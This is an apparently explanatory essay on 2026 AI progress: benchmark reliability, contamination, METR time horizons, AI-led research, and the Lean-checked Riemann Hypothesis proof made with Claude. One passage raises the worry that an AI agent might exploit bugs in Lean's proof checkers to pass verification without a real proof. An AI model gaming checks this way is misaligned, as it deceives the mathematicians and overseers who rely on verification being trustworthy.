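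Brockman's claim is even harder to test. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports him saying that the AGI era was now beginning and that people could date it from Astra, the model before it or the model after it, so no result from Astra could contradict him. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It has also built a benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) found no GDPval result for Astra in the announcement. The announcement includes a combined index of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, on which Astra scored 61.2, against 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A model can therefore improve enormously at unfamiliar games while hardly improving on a broader set of tasks.

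### Scores that changed after the launch

Some of the figures in OpenAI's announcement changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 very hard mathematics problems, the score of Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent, a difference of about four problems, and later recovered.

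OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have noise of a few percentage points and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Not every change helped Astra, and two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a score or rerun the test until it got a result it wanted. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI had published "barely any details" about the internal test of false statements, not even the number of questions.

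A company can also choose which honest result to report. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6 per cent, which matches the foundation's figure for maximum effort. The published score of 99.9 per cent matches the foundation's figure for high effort. OpenAI states on the page that it reports the best score at any effort level. The choice made little difference here, but it matters much more with the Standard harness, where the foundation's results range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

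### Flawed tests and leaked answers

A benchmark score is weak evidence of ability if the test is flawed. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

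These two faults push the score in opposite directions. According to the audit, about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. If nobody could pass those 82 without having seen the answers, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent. Leaked answers raise the score. A model that can solve 60 per cent of problems on its own but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test will score 70 per cent. The final score alone doesn't show how much each fault contributed.

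A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen in training. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at its release, compared with over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, so leaks into training data explain only part of the gap.

Keeping the questions secret does not fully solve the problem either, because developers can train a model on many similar ones. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. The testers presented the colours as numbers without saying which number stood for which colour, but Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Both matches were correct, presumably because the model had seen many such puzzles.

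ARC-AGI-3 may now have a similar problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse. One could also suspect OpenAI of training Astra on lookalike games, although nobody has shown that it did. The foundation tried to reduce this risk by making the private games different from the public ones.

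Landgrebe and Smith conclude from such cases that benchmarks are weak evidence for general intelligence. They concede that the flaws do not show that machines lack the abilities being tested, let alone that AGI is impossible.

### Tests that machines outgrow

Even a sound test stops being useful when systems get nearly everything right. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected its problem sets after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 that September, and Epoch declared the test saturated, 14 months after its launch.

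METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid a fixed maximum by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can do. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and looks at how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its "time horizon". *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). These are the times a skilled person would take, and the model may be much faster.

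METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success at a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*).

Here *H* is the time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls off. Suppose the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours. If a model succeeds at half of these, *H* is 16 hours whatever the value of *β*. If it succeeds at 80 per cent of them, *H* is longer than any task METR has tried, and METR has to extend the curve to estimate it. The estimate is then 64 hours if *β* = 1 and 256 hours if *β* = 0.5. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To measure longer horizons reliably, it would need longer tasks and people willing to spend days or weeks on each.

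Even a perfect score on the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark provides no evidence that Astra exceeds the best human minds, let alone greatly. The foundation caps the score for each game at 100 per cent, so a machine that needs a tenth as many actions as the human baseline scores no higher overall than one that needs slightly fewer. The baseline also comes from ordinary people at their first attempt. The foundation could remove the cap and recruit champion puzzle solvers, but a high score would still show superiority only at games that people designed for people to solve.

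### Fresh and unsolved problems

Testers can avoid most of these faults by using new or unsolved problems. A model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist when it was trained. Problems that have defeated experts also set a standard above that of an ordinary person, and the test has no fixed maximum because the supply of unsolved problems will not run out.

OpenAI's own results show how much a score can depend on whether the test material is new. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses in software into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 78.5 per cent. Because a model might have learned about those weaknesses in training, OpenAI also made a version from weaknesses found between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent. The newer set may simply be harder, so the drop does not measure exactly how much earlier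 exposure helped. Still, the newer scores show that Astra is far from mastering the task and far better than Sol at something neither could have memorised, while the original scores alone would suggest that Astra had mastered it and that Sol was not far behind.

Unsolved problems in mathematics are better still, because other people can check a proof. OpenAI credits Astra with helping to improve a record on the gaps between prime numbers. But a company can publish its successes without saying how many problems it tried, so a list of solved problems, unlike a benchmark score, doesn't show how often the machine fails. It also doesn't show whether a machine that solves famous problems in one subject is good at anything else.

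### Whether machines are improving machines

If AI systems could do AI research as well as their makers do, Good's intelligence explosion might begin, and disputes about puzzle games would matter much less. Two companies published evidence about this in September 2026.

Anthropic estimated how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share was less than 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which is a weakness because the ratings may reflect the developers' idea of what counts as leading or overstate the contribution of similar systems. But if the ratings had wrongly attributed a tenth of human-led work to Claude, the February figure would have been at least 10 per cent. The rise is therefore harder to attribute to bias than the level is, unless the raters or the kind of work changed between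 February and August.

Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, and automating 26 per cent of the work may not be enough to produce one. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74 per cent of the original time, making it 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace in this way. This calculation ignores any help Claude gives with the other 74 per cent and the time people spend checking its work. Good's hypothesis is about the pace of improvement, so the absence of a doubling matters more to it than the 26 per cent.

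OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities. It hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

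Outsiders can check such claims by giving an AI system a research question and letting experts judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two AI papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

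Two failures are too few to estimate how often such agents succeed. By the rule of succession, the next attempt would still have a one in four chance of success. Both models are also older than Astra, and the original authors may have judged the agents' work by how closely it resembled their own. But the result fits OpenAI's description of an intern, a system that can do the technical work if someone else decides what is worth doing and can tell whether the work has succeeded.

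## The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. By early December the proof had passed every completed computer check that anyone had reported, and he had not withdrawn it. But people had not finished reviewing a version in ordinary mathematical language, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not recognised the proof.

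### What the hypothesis says

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Nobody knows a simple rule for finding the next one, but Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are up to a given number. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and Gauss's formula gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann Hypothesis concerns how large such errors can get.

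Leonhard Euler had already connected the primes to an infinite sum, the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

He showed that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ) for every prime *p* gives the same value, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. When *s* is 2, the sum is about 1.645, and the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 alone multiply to about 1.595.

Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of ½, which puts them on a single vertical line.

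Each of those zeros adds a wave to the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x*. If every zero is on the line, the waves grow roughly like √*x*. A zero with a real part of 0.8 would add one that grows like *x*^0.8, which is a million times √*x* when *x* is 10²⁰. Computers have found trillions of zeros on the line and none off it, but a proof has to cover them all.

### How outsiders checked the proof

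Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 175,000 files of Lean code, some 17 million lines, but no readable paper. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. This means one computer is checking another's work, but *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that the kernel is a rule-bound program and not a statistical one like Claude.

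A valid proof can prove the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's standard "natural numbers" include zero, so someone who uses them to state the theorem has mistakenly written a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be worse, because Lean could accept a proof of it.

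The post lists four questions to ask about any such proof. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all of them:

- Does the formal statement express the Riemann Hypothesis? It is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement written for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so it was not written to suit this proof.
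- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- Does the code prove that statement? Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. The press attributed the phrase to the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which both endorsed the statement. Both groups have an interest in Lean's reputation, but university mathematicians also checked the proof. An author can add an unproved assumption to Lean, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, looked for such assumptions and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three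 standard axioms. A separately written checker also accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported similar results from MIT. Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help operate the checkers. Claude did not judge the proof, which would have been a weakness, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat the work.

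The checkers might also be wrong. AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He had just finished a checker and, assuming standard set theory, proved that it can never accept a false theorem. This checker accepted Alpöge's proof too.

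A readable claim can be much weaker than this. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, presented a five-page paper on the hypothesis. Daniel Litt told Gizmodo that it was "incorrect, or at best far from complete" (*Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*).

According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Clay's rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after publication. Alpöge therefore could not receive the prize before late 2028, even if a journal had published the proof at once. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Clay's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, though this was not a judgment on the code.

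### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October showed how little "checked in Lean" can mean when nobody asks these questions. Three of the papers, none with Lean code, were later retracted because of a sign error. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems came with code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. By mid-November nobody had systematically run the other tests on many of the papers, although the post gives no reason to expect failures.

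The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was unusually easy to check because it was already in Mathlib, a trusted library. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another of Clay's problems, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib, and a mistake in any definition could change its meaning. If a machine proved theorems about concepts that nobody had mastered, people could confirm that its proofs were valid without knowing what it had proved.

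The release also led to calls to formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that careless work would probably do lasting damage.

### Correct before anyone understood it

Alpöge wrote that he was publishing the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. In his note, he called a machine-written version of more than 250,000 pages an unreadable travesty of "slop". Three days later he admitted the length was a joke. The real figure is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

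The proof soon got much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two versions, one of about 300,000 lines that was meant to be more readable and one of 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking the shorter one the next day and found no errors.

Understanding the claimed proof was taking longer. Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide by 22 November, but it still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that left out the proof of a key arithmetic bound. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and no human had completed an independent review of either account.

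People can verify a machine's result before any of them understands it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903 Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The search reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the multiplication in minutes. Lean makes it possible to check arguments that are too long for anyone to follow. If a machine surpassed every mathematician at proving theorems, people with less ability could still judge its proofs, provided that they understood the questions. There is no comparable way to check a plan to prevent a war, so a claim that a machine is superior at almost all intellectual tasks would remain much harder to test.

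Mathematicians also want a proof to teach them something. Hector Pasten, a number theorist, said that a correct and understood proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" connecting different branches of mathematics. Experts can sometimes understand AI proofs. OpenAI's October release included work on the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis, a weaker statement that excludes zeros from a strip near the line where the real part is 1, and Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis* reports that human experts came to understand that proof. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, called the result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years.

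### What Alpöge chose and what Claude supplied

The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, which limits how many solutions certain equations can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if each of *N* solutions is a zero *m* times over, *N* is at most *d*/*m*. Making the zeros repeat more often improves the limit. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

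Alpöge says he chose the problem, set out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. A chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, replaced the repeated zeros. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

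According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the finished argument uses these chains to show that certain sums over primes stay below a limit on long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would be incompatible with that limit. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there can be none to the left either.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He has little mastery of some of the mathematics. He described Claude's parts by paraphrasing a machine-written summary, and warned that his description might make no sense. His timeline, which Claude compiled, runs from 6 October to 16 November. He also praised OpenAI, because he had recognised a simpler form of Stepanov's method in one of its results.

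Some mathematicians regard this as the work of a person with a very powerful tool. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, calls such partnerships "centaur science" and stresses that Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since his student days. Claude had also failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked in August, without his plan, according to Anthropic, though it found a new result about the zeta function in the attempt. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that even this was evidence of a capacity for research beyond solving the problems people supply. The comparison with November is imperfect, because Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he used, and OpenAI had published its results in between.

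But Claude differed from a calculator. A person who uses a calculator usually knows the method and could carry it out slowly, whereas Alpöge needed Lean to confirm steps that he could not yet explain. If a human colleague had contributed what he attributes to Claude, mathematicians would expect that colleague's name on the paper. As with Samuel's checkers program, the person who set up the work deserves credit, but we can't infer from this whether the person or the machine was better at it.

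Both readings fit the published facts. Neither Alpöge nor Claude solved the problem alone. Outsiders can't separate their contributions without the prompts, the failed attempts and the amount of computing involved, none of which Alpöge has released. It is also uncertain whether the proof required AI. Business Today reports that Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, responded to the news by releasing his own proof attempt after 12 years of work without AI. He cautioned that the rushed draft could contain errors.

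Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, draws the strongest conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that people had named this problem in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. His first point has some force, because it is hard to dismiss a problem named in advance as an easy target chosen afterwards. Forecasters had also expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and in October Tao suggested that people and AI might solve it together by 2050.

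Yudkowsky's second point is less secure. A mathematician can use Lean to check a proof in hours, but people disagree about what counts as better AI, and testing a new training method can take months. Claude also still couldn't explain its own proof well. The result is good evidence that a machine can outperform an expert at parts of research mathematics, which is much less than outperforming people at almost everything.

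### The date of the announcement

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day before Alpöge published. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he made the discovery late on 15 November and asked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, whether he could announce it. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and wrote that there was "a constraint to respect", which he did not explain. He said the "obvious cynical view" was false and that he could not bear to wait longer.

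The news came a few days too late to raise the price of Anthropic's first share sale, although good news also helps a newly listed company. Anyone with a large enough computer can test the proof, but readers have only his word for how much Claude contributed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells Claude.

### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

A bitter dispute over credit had already broken out in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and another of Clay's million-dollar problems is whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described progress he had made on such questions with Alpöge, who was working in a personal capacity. Hours later OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem in a version where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Computational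 Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after a cryptic post by Alpöge led people at the company to think Anthropic had solved one of Clay's problems. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Both sides had used Lean, but a formal proof does not show who had an idea first or what they knew of a rival's work.
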